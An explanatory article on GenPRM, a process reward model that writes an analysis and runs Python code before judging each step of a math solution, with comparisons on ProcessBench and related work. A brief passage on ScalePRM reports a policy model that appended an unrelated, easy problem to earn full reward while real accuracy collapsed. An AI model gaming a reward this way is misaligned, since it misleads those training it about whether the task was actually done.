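# GenPRM: a process reward model that reasons and runs code before judging each step

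## Checking reasoning step by step, and what GenPRM adds

GenPRM is a language model that checks mathematical solutions one step at a time. For each step, it writes a short analysis and a Python program to test the step, reads the program's output, and then answers Yes if the step is right or No if it is wrong. The name is short for "generative process reward model". A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. GenPRM is generative because it writes text before giving its score, whereas most earlier PRMs gave only a number.

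Eleven researchers at Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Harbin Institute of Technology developed GenPRM. They posted the paper on 1 April 2025. The final version, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *GenPRM*, appeared on 14 March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. The team released its code, its training data (about 23,000 examples) and the models. Hugging Face's *GenPRM* (2025), a page on the model-sharing platform, lists models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All three start from open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning generated by its larger model R1.

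### Why score the steps

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working before the answer. In this literature the model that writes the solutions is the policy model. Where a problem has a known answer, grading is cheap: a program compares the two final answers. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from such grades to give one score to a whole solution. Final answers can mislead, though. Suppose a problem asks what fraction of a 64-litre tank 16 litres will fill, and the policy model writes:

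- Step 1: The fraction is 16/64.
- Step 2: Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 below, which leaves 1/4.
- Step 3: The tank is 1/4 full.

The final answer is correct, but Step 2 is invalid. The same cancelling would turn 36/64 into 3/4, but 36/64 is actually 9/16. A program that compares only final answers marks this solution correct, and an ORM trained on that mark learns to give it a high score. A PRM can learn to reject Step 2, but only if someone or something has labelled the step as wrong.

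Solutions like this are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians to read solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with a right final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest Olympiad-level set.

Both kinds of reward model can serve as verifiers, which judge another model's work. In best-of-N, the policy model writes N solutions and the user keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the N solutions, so it needs no verifier. Both methods are forms of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when running a model, rather than when training it, to get better results.

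### From human labels to written critiques

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gave large-scale evidence for scoring steps. People marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A PRM built from GPT-4 and trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both an ORM and majority voting at every N, by a margin that grew with N.

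Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was imperfect because the ORM had been trained on a different and much larger set of solutions. They repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of step-level data explains the disagreement. They also prefer step scores for safety reasons, because a right answer is only a proxy for good reasoning, and a model rewarded for the proxy may learn to exploit it.

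Human labels are expensive, especially when the labeller has to be good at mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps automatically. A second language model wrote eight continuations from the end of each step, each leading to a final answer. The step's Monte Carlo score (MC score) is the share of continuations that reach the known correct answer. They trained on hard labels, which are positive if at least one continuation succeeds. This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions, nearly six times as many as PRM800K.

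The gains were modest. With a 67-billion-parameter policy model writing 256 solutions per problem, the Math-Shepherd PRM chose a correct one for 47.0% of the 500 MATH problems, against 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. The labels can also mark an invalid step as correct. In the tank example, nearly every continuation from Step 2 will end at 1/4, so the absurd cancelling gets a positive label. GenPRM still samples continuations, but it turns them into labels using a different rule, called relative progress estimation, and adds a separate check on the result.

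The PRMs of Lightman and Wang gave a score without an explanation. In August 2024, two groups published reward models that write text before giving a score. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), at Databricks, MIT and the University of California, San Diego, built Critique-out-Loud, which rates a chat assistant's replies. An ordinary reward model judges a reply in a single pass through the network, but Critique-out-Loud writes a critique of the reply and then predicts a score from it.

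Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, brought the idea to mathematics in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). Their verifier reasons about a solution in writing, then answers Yes or No to whether it is correct. The probability of Yes is the score. In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for one streaming service, plus two more at $10 each with 20% off for the pair. The solution being checked treats $10 as the price of the pair rather than of each service, so it computes a discounted price of $8 instead of $16 and a saving of $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999. The verifier that reasoned first recomputed the price of the pair, found the error, and gave an average score of 0.0015.

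The wider results are consistent with this single example. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, best-of-N with the reasoning verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. That verifier gives one final verdict per solution, while GenPRM judges every step and can also run code. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) classifies GenPRM as generative verification applied to each step.

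### Three designs for a step checker

Zhao and colleagues compare three designs. Each reads the problem, the steps so far and the step being judged, but they differ in what they do between reading and scoring. GenPRM adds code to the generative design, so it has its own row in the table.

| Design | Takes in | Puts out | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative PRM | Problem, earlier steps, current step | A number between 0 and 1 | That number |
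| Direct generative PRM | The same | Yes or No | Probability of Yes |
| Generative PRM | The same, plus its own analyses of earlier steps | An analysis of the current step, then Yes or No | Probability of Yes, given the analyses |
| GenPRM | The same, plus its earlier code and what that code printed | An analysis and Python code; after the code has run, Yes or No | Probability of Yes, given the analyses, the code and its output |

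A discriminative PRM is a language model with a scoring layer in place of the layer that predicts words. If p is its score for a step, the training penalty is −log p when the label is positive and −log(1 − p) when it is negative, which pushes scores towards 1 for good steps and 0 for bad ones. A direct generative PRM keeps the word-predicting layer and learns to produce Yes or No as the next word. Zhao and colleagues class both as classifiers because both judge a step without first writing out any reasoning.

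A generative PRM learns from examples that contain a rationale (the written analysis and, in GenPRM's case, code) followed by a verdict. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these two stages "think" and "judge". They note that many such systems compute the score from the probabilities of Yes and No alone, rescaled to add up to 1. Since earlier rationales stay in the input, a check on the fifth step can use the model's analysis of the third.

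The designs also differ in how much they gain when a user spends extra computation checking the same step repeatedly. A discriminative PRM returns the same number every time because its calculation involves no randomness. A direct generative PRM could sample Yes or No on each run, but averaging those samples would only approximate a probability the user could already read off exactly. A generative PRM picks its words partly at random, so it writes a different rationale on each run, and each rationale leads to its own probability of Yes. Averaging these probabilities reduces the effect of a mistake in any one rationale.

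This helps more when the checks make independent mistakes. If each check were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of three checks would be right 78% of the time. But if the model has a theorem wrong, most of its rationales will repeat the error and averaging won't remove it. GenPRM therefore reports both Pass@1, the result from a single check, and Maj@8, the result from averaging eight. "Maj" stands for majority voting, although the procedure averages probabilities and then passes or fails the step at a threshold of 0.5.

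### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Best-of-N tests a verifier only indirectly, because the result also depends on the policy model that wrote the solutions. ProcessBench, released by Alibaba's Qwen team in December 2024, tests verifiers directly. Each of its 3,400 cases has a problem, a solution split into steps, and a label that identifies the earliest wrong step or indicates that there is none. The cases are grouped into four subsets by the existing collection their problems come from, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two subsets are at Olympiad level.

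One task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The correct answer is 152. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°, but then gets cos(−28°) by using cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The next step turns this into cos 28°, which is valid but starts from a wrong result. People could reasonably disagree about whether a checker should pass that step, so checkers on the benchmark only have to find the earliest error.

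The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, passed an entry test and could consult a reference solution. Three of them judged each case. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator and then, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The team discarded the roughly 30% of cases where this never happened. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels on the hardest problems may be wrong, and that the discarded cases may have included especially difficult ones.

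The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the checker must identify exactly the first wrong step, with accuracy on fully correct solutions, where it must flag no errors. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. A checker that marked every step correct would get 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on correct ones. Its F1 would be 0, even though the ordinary average of the two is 50.

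In the longer preprint, *GenPRM* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model scores 67.7% on the flawed GSM8K solutions and 94.0% on the correct ones. That is about 140 of 207 and 181 of 193. The calculation is

F1 = 2 × 67.7 × 94.0 / (67.7 + 94.0) = 78.7,

a little below the ordinary average of 80.9. The model's weakness on this subset is missed or misplaced errors much more than false alarms, which the single figure hides. The headline number for a checker is the plain average of its four F1 scores, so the 400 grade-school cases weigh as much as each set of 1,000 harder ones. The test remains in use: *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), from September, reports the same F1 and takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error.

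When ProcessBench came out, PRMs did badly on it. Math-Shepherd's averaged 31.5, and the best of the other open PRMs reached 42.1. A PRM that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K's human labels got 56.5, but it also started from a newer base model than Math-Shepherd's, so the labels may explain only part of the gap. Some general-purpose models did better without being trained to check steps. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model built for long written reasoning, averaged 71.5 when prompted to find the first error, with a vote over eight attempts, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 87.9 with a single attempt. Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of such models to their ability to reason before giving a verdict. Size may have helped too, since QwQ has more than four times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter PRMs. GenPRM tries to bring that kind of reasoning to a small step checker by training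 it on rationales written by QwQ-32B, a later model in the same series.

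## Making the training data: step labels and written checks

Each training example for GenPRM contains a problem, a solution split into steps, and a written check of each step that ends in a verdict. Zhao and colleagues produced the data with three models from Alibaba's Qwen series. One wrote the solutions, another supplied the Monte Carlo scores, and QwQ-32B wrote the checks. People supplied the problems and their known final answers, but did not label the steps or write the checks.

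### Solutions and Monte Carlo scores

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, wrote solutions to the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Zhao and colleagues started every response with "Step 1:" and the model continued in that format, so the step divisions came from its own output. The common method of cutting a solution at every blank line can break one piece of reasoning into several fragments.

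The researchers wanted both right and wrong solutions to every problem. Wrong solutions are scarce on easy problems and right ones are scarce on hard problems, so they sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem. They dropped any problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 2,048 samples have about an 87% chance of including at least one right solution.

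A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then wrote the continuations for each step's MC score. Math-Shepherd used eight continuations for every step, but GenPRM used 128 if the first model had solved the problem less than 10% of the time, 64 from 10% up to 90%, and 32 above that. Hard problems need more because success is rare even after a sound step. If the true chance of success is 2%, all eight continuations will fail 85% of the time and the step will score zero, whereas all 128 will fail only 8% of the time.

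### Turning scores into labels

Hard labels accept any step with a score above zero, but Zhao and colleagues found that many such steps were in fact wrong. Their alternative, relative progress estimation (RPE), compares the score after a step with the score before it:

P = (MC score after the step) / (MC score before the step)

The step counts as right if P is at least 0.8. For the first step, the score before it is the share of complete solutions that were right. This is never zero, because the authors dropped the problems with no right solutions. Once a score reaches zero, they set all later scores in that solution to zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but they evidently meant to count every step after the first zero as wrong.

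Suppose the model solves a problem in 32 of 64 attempts. After Step 1, 28 of 64 continuations succeed, after Step 2 only 12 do, and after Step 3 none do. The ratio of each count to the previous one is 28/32 = 0.875 for Step 1, 12/28 ≈ 0.43 for Step 2 and 0/12 = 0 for Step 3. RPE labels only Step 1 correct, so the first error is at Step 2. With hard labels, Steps 1 and 2 are both correct and the first error is at Step 3.

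The threshold is 0.8 because the scores are noisy, so a step can cut the chance of success by a fifth and still pass. A score near 0.5 from 64 continuations has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 64), or about 0.06. If a sound step leaves the true chance at exactly 0.5, the two measured scores will still differ by luck, and their ratio will fall below 1 nearly half the time. A threshold of 1 would therefore reject the step nearly half the time, while a threshold of 0.8 rejects it about one time in ten.

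The noise is worse on hard problems, even with the extra sampling. If the true chance of reaching the correct answer is 0.05 both before and after a harmless step, and each score comes from 128 continuations, RPE rejects the step about a third of the time.

RPE can accept a bad first step because the score before it comes from the general-purpose model and the score after it comes from the mathematics model. Suppose the general-purpose model solves a problem 40% of the time and the mathematics model 60%. A bad first step that cuts the mathematics model's chance from 60% to 36% gets a ratio of 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, which RPE accepts.

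### How much the choice of rule matters

Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM with several labelling rules and compared the results on ProcessBench. One family of rules uses the difference between the two scores instead of their ratio. The table shows each rule applied to the example above, along with the F1 from a single check per step.

| What the rule measures | Step is right if | Steps accepted in the example | F1 (Pass@1) |
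|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the step (hard label) | above 0 | 1, 2 | 73.2 |
| Score after minus score before | at least −0.1 | 1 | 74.1 |
| Score after minus score before | at least −0.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 74.1 |
| Score after minus score before | at least −0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 74.3 |
| Score after divided by score before | at least 0.1 | 1, 2 | 73.5 |
| Score after divided by score before | at least 0.5 | 1 | 73.5 |
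| Score after divided by score before (RPE as used) | at least 0.8 | 1 | 75.2 |
| Score after divided by score before | at least 1.0 | none | 72.3 |

RPE with a threshold of 0.8 scores two points higher than hard labels. The longer preprint shows the same gap when GenPRM averages eight checks. RPE scores 80.5, hard labels score 78.5, and the best difference rule scores 80.2.

These gaps are weak evidence. The paper gives no error bars. Based on the number of test cases alone, each average F1 has a standard error of a little under one point, and retraining the model would add more variation. A gap of two points is suggestive, but 0.3 is well within the noise. The thresholds were also compared on ProcessBench, the same benchmark used for the headline results, and picking the best of several settings on the test set inflates that setting's score. At a threshold of 0.5, RPE is barely better than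 hard labels.

The results for the difference rules are odd. Taken literally, the −0.5 rule accepts all three steps in the example, even the one after which every continuation failed, yet it beat hard labels by a point. The authors may have counted any step with a score of zero as wrong regardless. Another likely reason is that, as described below, they keep a solution for training only if QwQ's verdicts match the labels on every step. The rule therefore only affects which of QwQ's checks they keep.

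### Progress is not the same as correctness

GenPRM has to judge whether a step is valid, but RPE measures whether the step made the right answer less likely, so its labels can be wrong. In the tank problem, the invalid cancelling does not lower the chance of reaching 1/4, so RPE marks it correct, as hard labels do. RPE can also mark a true statement wrong if it leads into a calculation that the model rarely finishes.

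Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measured progress for a different purpose. They wanted step scores that help a model search for an answer or learn by trial and error. They argue that such scores shouldn't only track correctness, because a model may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on its way to the answer. Instead, they score each step by how much it changes the chance of success. In one of their illustrations, a search that looks only at the chance of success keeps a step that made a promising solution slightly worse (by 0.05) and drops one that made a weaker solution much better (by 0.20). Scoring the change avoids this. Search with verifiers trained to predict progress was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions. This is good evidence that measuring progress helps search, but it doesn't show that progress labels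 locate errors well.

Setlur and colleagues also found that the choice of model for the continuations matters. A very capable model succeeds from good and bad steps alike, so its scores for the two are similar. The same applies to GenPRM, where RPE will accept more bad steps the more often the mathematics model recovers from them.

The most direct evidence on finding errors comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained discriminative PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and had it choose among eight solutions per problem on seven mathematics benchmarks.

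| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even with less than a third as much data as the team's own set. The team's Monte Carlo labels scored highest in the best-of-8 test, but the differences were small, and plain majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2%. Still, the pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that Monte Carlo labels teach a model to predict success rather than to check validity.

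Monte Carlo labels can also mark sound steps as wrong. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels passed only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This is probably because all eight continuations often fail on such hard problems, even when they start from a sound step. Zhang and colleagues tested only labels based on the score after a step, so their results don't show how much RPE would have helped.

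Their remedy, consensus filtering, kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on those did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering with the Monte Carlo labels thus allowed training on less data, but added little accuracy over using the judge alone.

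The same study compared hard labels with soft labels, which use the MC score itself as the training target. The two did about equally well on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering cut the set to 1.5 million. Zhao and colleagues cite this result to support yes-or-no labels, and they also adopted the filter.

### Written checks and the consensus filter

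In GenPRM's pipeline, QwQ-32B checks each step in the format that GenPRM learns to copy. It writes an analysis and a Python script, then gives a verdict after the script has run. Zhao and colleagues observed that QwQ could correct itself if the script's output contradicted its analysis.

They then compared the verdicts with the RPE labels and discarded the whole solution if the two disagreed on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples, which implies about 47,000 candidates at the start. The longer preprint describes the 23,000 as problems, but that must be a mistake, because the pipeline starts from only 7,500 problems.

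Discarding whole solutions probably biases the data towards short ones. If the two sources had a 90% chance of agreeing on each step, independent of the other steps, 73% of three-step solutions would be kept but only 35% of ten-step solutions.

The filter also can't correct the label in cases like the tank problem. If QwQ marks the invalid cancelling as an error, its No conflicts with RPE's Yes and the filter discards the solution. QwQ might also fail to detect the error, since a script that compares 16/64 with 1/4 will print "True". Both labels are then Yes, and the invalid step enters the training data as valid. Either way, GenPRM gets no correctly labelled example of an invalid step that doesn't lower the chance of success, so it has to learn to catch such steps from examples of other errors.

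### Training and the amount of data

Zhao and colleagues used the 23,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text word by word. They used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The starting DeepSeek models could already write long chains of reasoning, so they mainly had to learn to apply that ability to checking.

That may be why so little data was enough. GenPRM scored 71.7 on ProcessBench when trained on a quarter of the examples (fewer than 6,000), 74.5 with half, and 75.2 with the full set. The last doubling added only 0.7 points, which is within the noise, so more examples of the same kind would probably help little. Harder or more varied problems might still help, since every example comes from MATH.

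### Labels without known answers

RPE works only on problems with known final answers. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used repeated checking instead in *ScalePRM*. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. For each solution, they then picked one written check at random from those that matched the vote on every step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the resulting 63,000 or so examples.

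The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. Training on a single check per solution gave 63.9, and training on checks by a verifier that had seen the correct answer gave 66.4. Rahman and colleagues think seeing the correct answer can mislead a verifier into passing flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and rejecting sound ones when it is wrong. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check did on 76%.

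The gain from voting is convincing, but the 1.1-point lead over the verifier that saw the answer is too small to show that seeing the answer hurts. The result also doesn't mean that GenPRM could do without its Monte Carlo scores, because the study didn't test Monte Carlo labels or include GenPRM, and it used a different base model. Voting also can't remove a mistake that most of the 16 checks share, whereas a known answer may help to expose it.

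A version of the ScalePRM model that, like GenPRM, wrote out its reasoning before each verdict scored 65.7, lower than the 67.5 of the version that gave only verdicts. Rahman and colleagues note that their base model was not a reasoning model and suggest that starting from one could improve the checks.

The version with written reasoning provided more useful rewards for training a policy model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained on that PRM's verdicts, compared with 43.9% when the rewards came from checking final answers against known ones. Training with the PRM worked only with strict rules for formatting solutions. Without them, the policy model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The PRM gave these responses full marks while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

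## Judging a step: reasoning, running code and repeating the check

GenPRM judges the steps of a solution one at a time, in order. For each step, it writes an analysis and a script. A separate program runs the script and adds the printed output to the text. After reading the output, the model sometimes writes another script before giving its verdict. The analysis, scripts, outputs and verdict all stay in its input when it judges the next step.

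The score for step t is the probability of Yes at the end of that text:

rₜ = P(Yes | x, a₁…aₜ, v₁…vₜ, f₁…fₜ)

Here x is the problem, a₁…aₜ are the solution's steps up to the current one, v₁…vₜ are GenPRM's rationales for those steps, and f₁…fₜ are the outputs of its scripts. The formula does not include later steps, so GenPRM judges each step without using the ones after it.

With N separate checks, the score is the average:

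rₜ = (1/N) × Σᵢ P(Yes | x, a₁…aₜ, vⁱ₁…vⁱₜ, fⁱ₁…fⁱₜ)

The superscript i is the index of the run. Each run builds on its own earlier rationales, so a misreading of Step 1 in one run does not spread to the others.

The 0.5 threshold applies to this average, so the result can differ from a majority vote. If five checks give 0.6 and three give 0.02, most scores are above 0.5, but the average is 0.38, so the step fails.

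### A case where the code catches the error

The *GenPRM* preprint shows a full check of one step. The problem is to simplify cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°. The solution first uses the identity cos(90° − x) = sin x to replace cos 86° with sin 2°. The identity is correct, but 90 − 86 is 4, so the replacement should be sin 4°.

GenPRM makes the same mistake in its written analysis, where it writes 86° as 90° − 2° and judges the step accurate. Its script then uses an algebra library to test whether cos 86° − sin 2° simplifies to zero, and prints "False".

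The model first attributes this to the symbolic test, writing that the two values are numerically equal even if the test fails. That is plausible, because algebra libraries sometimes fail to simplify an expression that equals zero. A second script compares the decimal values and also prints "False". The model then suggests rounding as a possible cause, writes out the two values (about 0.070 and 0.035), and reverses its conclusion several more times. Finally, it subtracts 86 from 90 correctly, finds that the step should have used sin 4°, and answers No.

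The code showed that something was wrong, but the model still had to work out what. It could also have accepted its first reason for dismissing the result and judged the step correct.

In the preprint's other example, GenPRM's written analysis identifies an error without using code. A solution to an ellipse problem rewrites 9 − 9/4 as 27/4 − 9/4, but 9 equals 36/4.

### How much the code adds

Zhao and colleagues tested how much each part of the rationales contributes by training 7-billion-parameter models on different parts. They also made the fully trained model skip parts when checking. The scores below are ProcessBench F1 with eight checks.

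| Trained to write | Writes when checking | Script is run | F1 (Maj@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Verdict only | – | 60.0 |
| Code | Code | No | 64.2 |
| Code | Code | Yes | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Analysis | – | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Code | No | 61.5 |
| Analysis and code | Code | Yes | 66.5 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | – | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code | No | 79.9 |
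| Analysis and code | Analysis and code | Yes | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis, which alone raises the score from 60.0 to 78.8. Adding code to the analysis helps little. The fully trained model scores 79.3 with analysis only and 80.5 with both, and half of that 1.2-point gain appears even without running the script. Running the script helps the model trained only to write code much more, adding 5.4 points.

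The 1.2-point gain from running code is close to the noise and varies by benchmark. In the fully trained model, code adds 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on Omni-MATH but lowers the OlympiadBench score by 0.3. The model trained on analysis alone scores 80.5 on OlympiadBench, compared with 78.4 for the full GenPRM. A likely reason is that short scripts are good at testing arithmetic and identities, which the model can often check in writing anyway. They are less useful for catching a missing case or an unjustified claim.

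*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later found a similarly small effect. It compared its verifier, which can run Python up to three times while checking a solution, with a version without Python. Each version picked the best of 32, 64 or 128 solutions. Python raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points on 500 MATH problems and by 0.5 to 2.6 points on a set of Chinese college-entrance questions.

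In mathematics, running code improves a little on reasoning alone because it catches some errors that the reasoning misses. It helps more with questions about tables, which the next section covers.

### ProcessBench results in 2025

The table compares GenPRM with other checkers, using the detailed results in the preprint. The two middle columns are plain averages over the four subsets. The Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models are discriminative PRMs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained with consensus filtering.

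| Checker | First error found (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generative PRM, 7B | 49.7 | 75.9 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-1.5B, one check | 46.6 | 77.0 | 57.3 |
| GenPRM-1.5B, eight checks | 52.0 | 85.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check | 68.5 | 83.8 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks | 73.5 | 89.3 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, one check | 74.1 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight checks | 78.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |
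| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 62.7 | 88.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 71.4 | 86.7 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 73.0 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | 81.9 | 95.1 | 87.9 |

The direct generative PRM was trained on the same 23,000 examples as GenPRM, but without the rationales. A single check by GenPRM-7B outperforms it by 18.8 percentage points at finding the first error in flawed solutions and by 7.9 points at passing correct ones. So most of the gain from writing rationales is in finding errors, as Zhao and colleagues also note.

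GenPRM's lead over the best discriminative PRMs of the same size is much smaller. A single GenPRM check scores 75.2, compared with 74.3 for Universal-PRM-7B and 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. GenPRM finds more errors than the Qwen model but also raises more false alarms. One false alarm is enough to fail a correct solution, so a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will reject about 18% of correct ten-step solutions.

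Averaging eight checks removes many of these false alarms and finds more errors. It helps most on hard problems, adding 7.0 points to GenPRM-7B's score on Omni-MATH but only 2.3 on GSM8K.

For GenPRM-1.5B, the smallest model, averaging eight checks slightly lowers the GSM8K score, from 52.8 to 51.3. The model passes more of the correct solutions (97.4%, up from 92.7%) but finds slightly fewer errors (34.8%, down from 37.0%). The drop in errors found amounts to about five of the 207 flawed solutions, so it may be chance. It is also consistent with how averaging works, because when most of a model's rationales miss an error, the average does too, even if a few rationales identify it. One table in the preprint lists this model's eight-check GSM8K score as 81.0, which is the 7-billion-parameter model's score, apparently copied by mistake.

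### Do the headline comparisons hold up?

The abstract highlights that two small models, GenPRM-7B and GenPRM-1.5B, outperform Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and GPT-4o, respectively. Both results depend on averaging eight checks. With one check, GenPRM-7B scores 3.1 points below the 72-billion-parameter model, and GenPRM-1.5B scores 4.6 points below GPT-4o.

The comparison with the 72-billion-parameter model gives the smaller model eight written reviews per check and the larger one a single pass with no written reasoning. It shows that a user can make up for a smaller model by using more computation on each check, but not that the smaller model needs less computation overall. Its 1.5-point lead over GPT-4o is within the noise and comes entirely from the harder subsets. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scores 79.2 and the smaller model scores 51.3.

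The AAAI version of *GenPRM* lists QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training rationales, at 83.7, above every GenPRM result. GenPRM-32B, which is the same size, reaches 77.6 with one check and 82.6 with eight. Filtering QwQ-32B's rationales against Monte Carlo labels therefore did not produce a model better than QwQ-32B itself. Anyone who can run a 32-billion-parameter model and only wants to locate errors may do better to use QwQ-32B directly. GenPRM is more useful at 7 billion parameters, where it gets within 3.2 points of QwQ-32B using eight checks.

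The comparison is slightly uneven, because a general-purpose model prompted as a judge is given the whole solution. GenPRM judges each step without access to the later ones, which may contain clues to an earlier mistake.

Neither version of the GenPRM paper reports how well the starting model checks solutions before training. *DeepCritic* (2025), a paper on another trained checker, reports scores for the 7-billion-parameter starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Prompted as a judge, the model scores 71.9 on GSM8K, 69.9 on MATH, 56.4 on OlympiadBench and 46.8 on Omni-MATH, averaging about 61. GenPRM's training therefore added roughly 14 points to the average for a single check, with gains of 7 points on GSM8K and 23 on Omni-MATH, even though all the training problems came from MATH. These gains are approximate because the two papers used different prompts.

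The direct generative PRM, trained on 23,000 sets of labels without rationales, scored 60.0. The untrained model scored about the same, 61, by reasoning in its own way.

### Step checking in 2026

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) appear to have tested GenPRM-7B independently in *GPRM*. They list its ProcessBench score as 74.3, close to the original 75.2. The subset scores changed more, with GSM8K falling from 78.7 to 73.7 and Omni-MATH rising from 69.8 to 73.8. The overall result seems reproducible, but small differences on a single subset mean little.

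*PRMBench* (2025) groups its test cases into nine categories, including redundant steps and circular reasoning. GenPRM-7B scored 67.4 overall, slightly above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (65.5) and GPT-4o (66.8). Its lowest score was 53.0, on redundant steps. This is unsurprising, because GenPRM learned to judge whether steps are correct, and redundant steps usually are correct. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 68.8, but *PRMBench* tested it on only 394 cases, so its score is not directly comparable with GenPRM-7B's.

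GPRM reads the whole solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps before judging a step. The 14-billion-parameter version scores 74.6 on PRMBench and 75.8 on ProcessBench. The gains claimed in the abstract, 7.8 and 5.4 points over strong baselines, match its leads over R-PRM-7B-DPO. It leads GenPRM-7B, which is half its size, by 7.2 points on PRMBench but only 1.5 on ProcessBench.

GenPRM-7B scores about 75 on ProcessBench without seeing later steps, so some designs may not need them. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that seeing later steps is essential, because an early version of their 4-billion-parameter model, GPRM, dropped from 72.3 to 56.3 on the same benchmark without them. But that drop only shows how much GPRM relies on later steps.

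GenPRM only learned to copy written examples, and Zhao and colleagues named reinforcement learning as a direction for future work. GPRM's training ended with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. This stage added 1.0 point on PRMBench and 2.0 on ProcessBench for the 4-billion-parameter GPRM.

Other groups have used reinforcement learning to train critics without any step labels. *RefCritic* (July 2025) reported an average score of 77 on ProcessBench for a critic trained this way. Its critiques grew during training from about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 8,000.

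Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, went further with a method called TIPS. The model reasons about a solution, labels every step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the step labels, but checking the steps well should help the model make the prediction, so training can still improve the checking.

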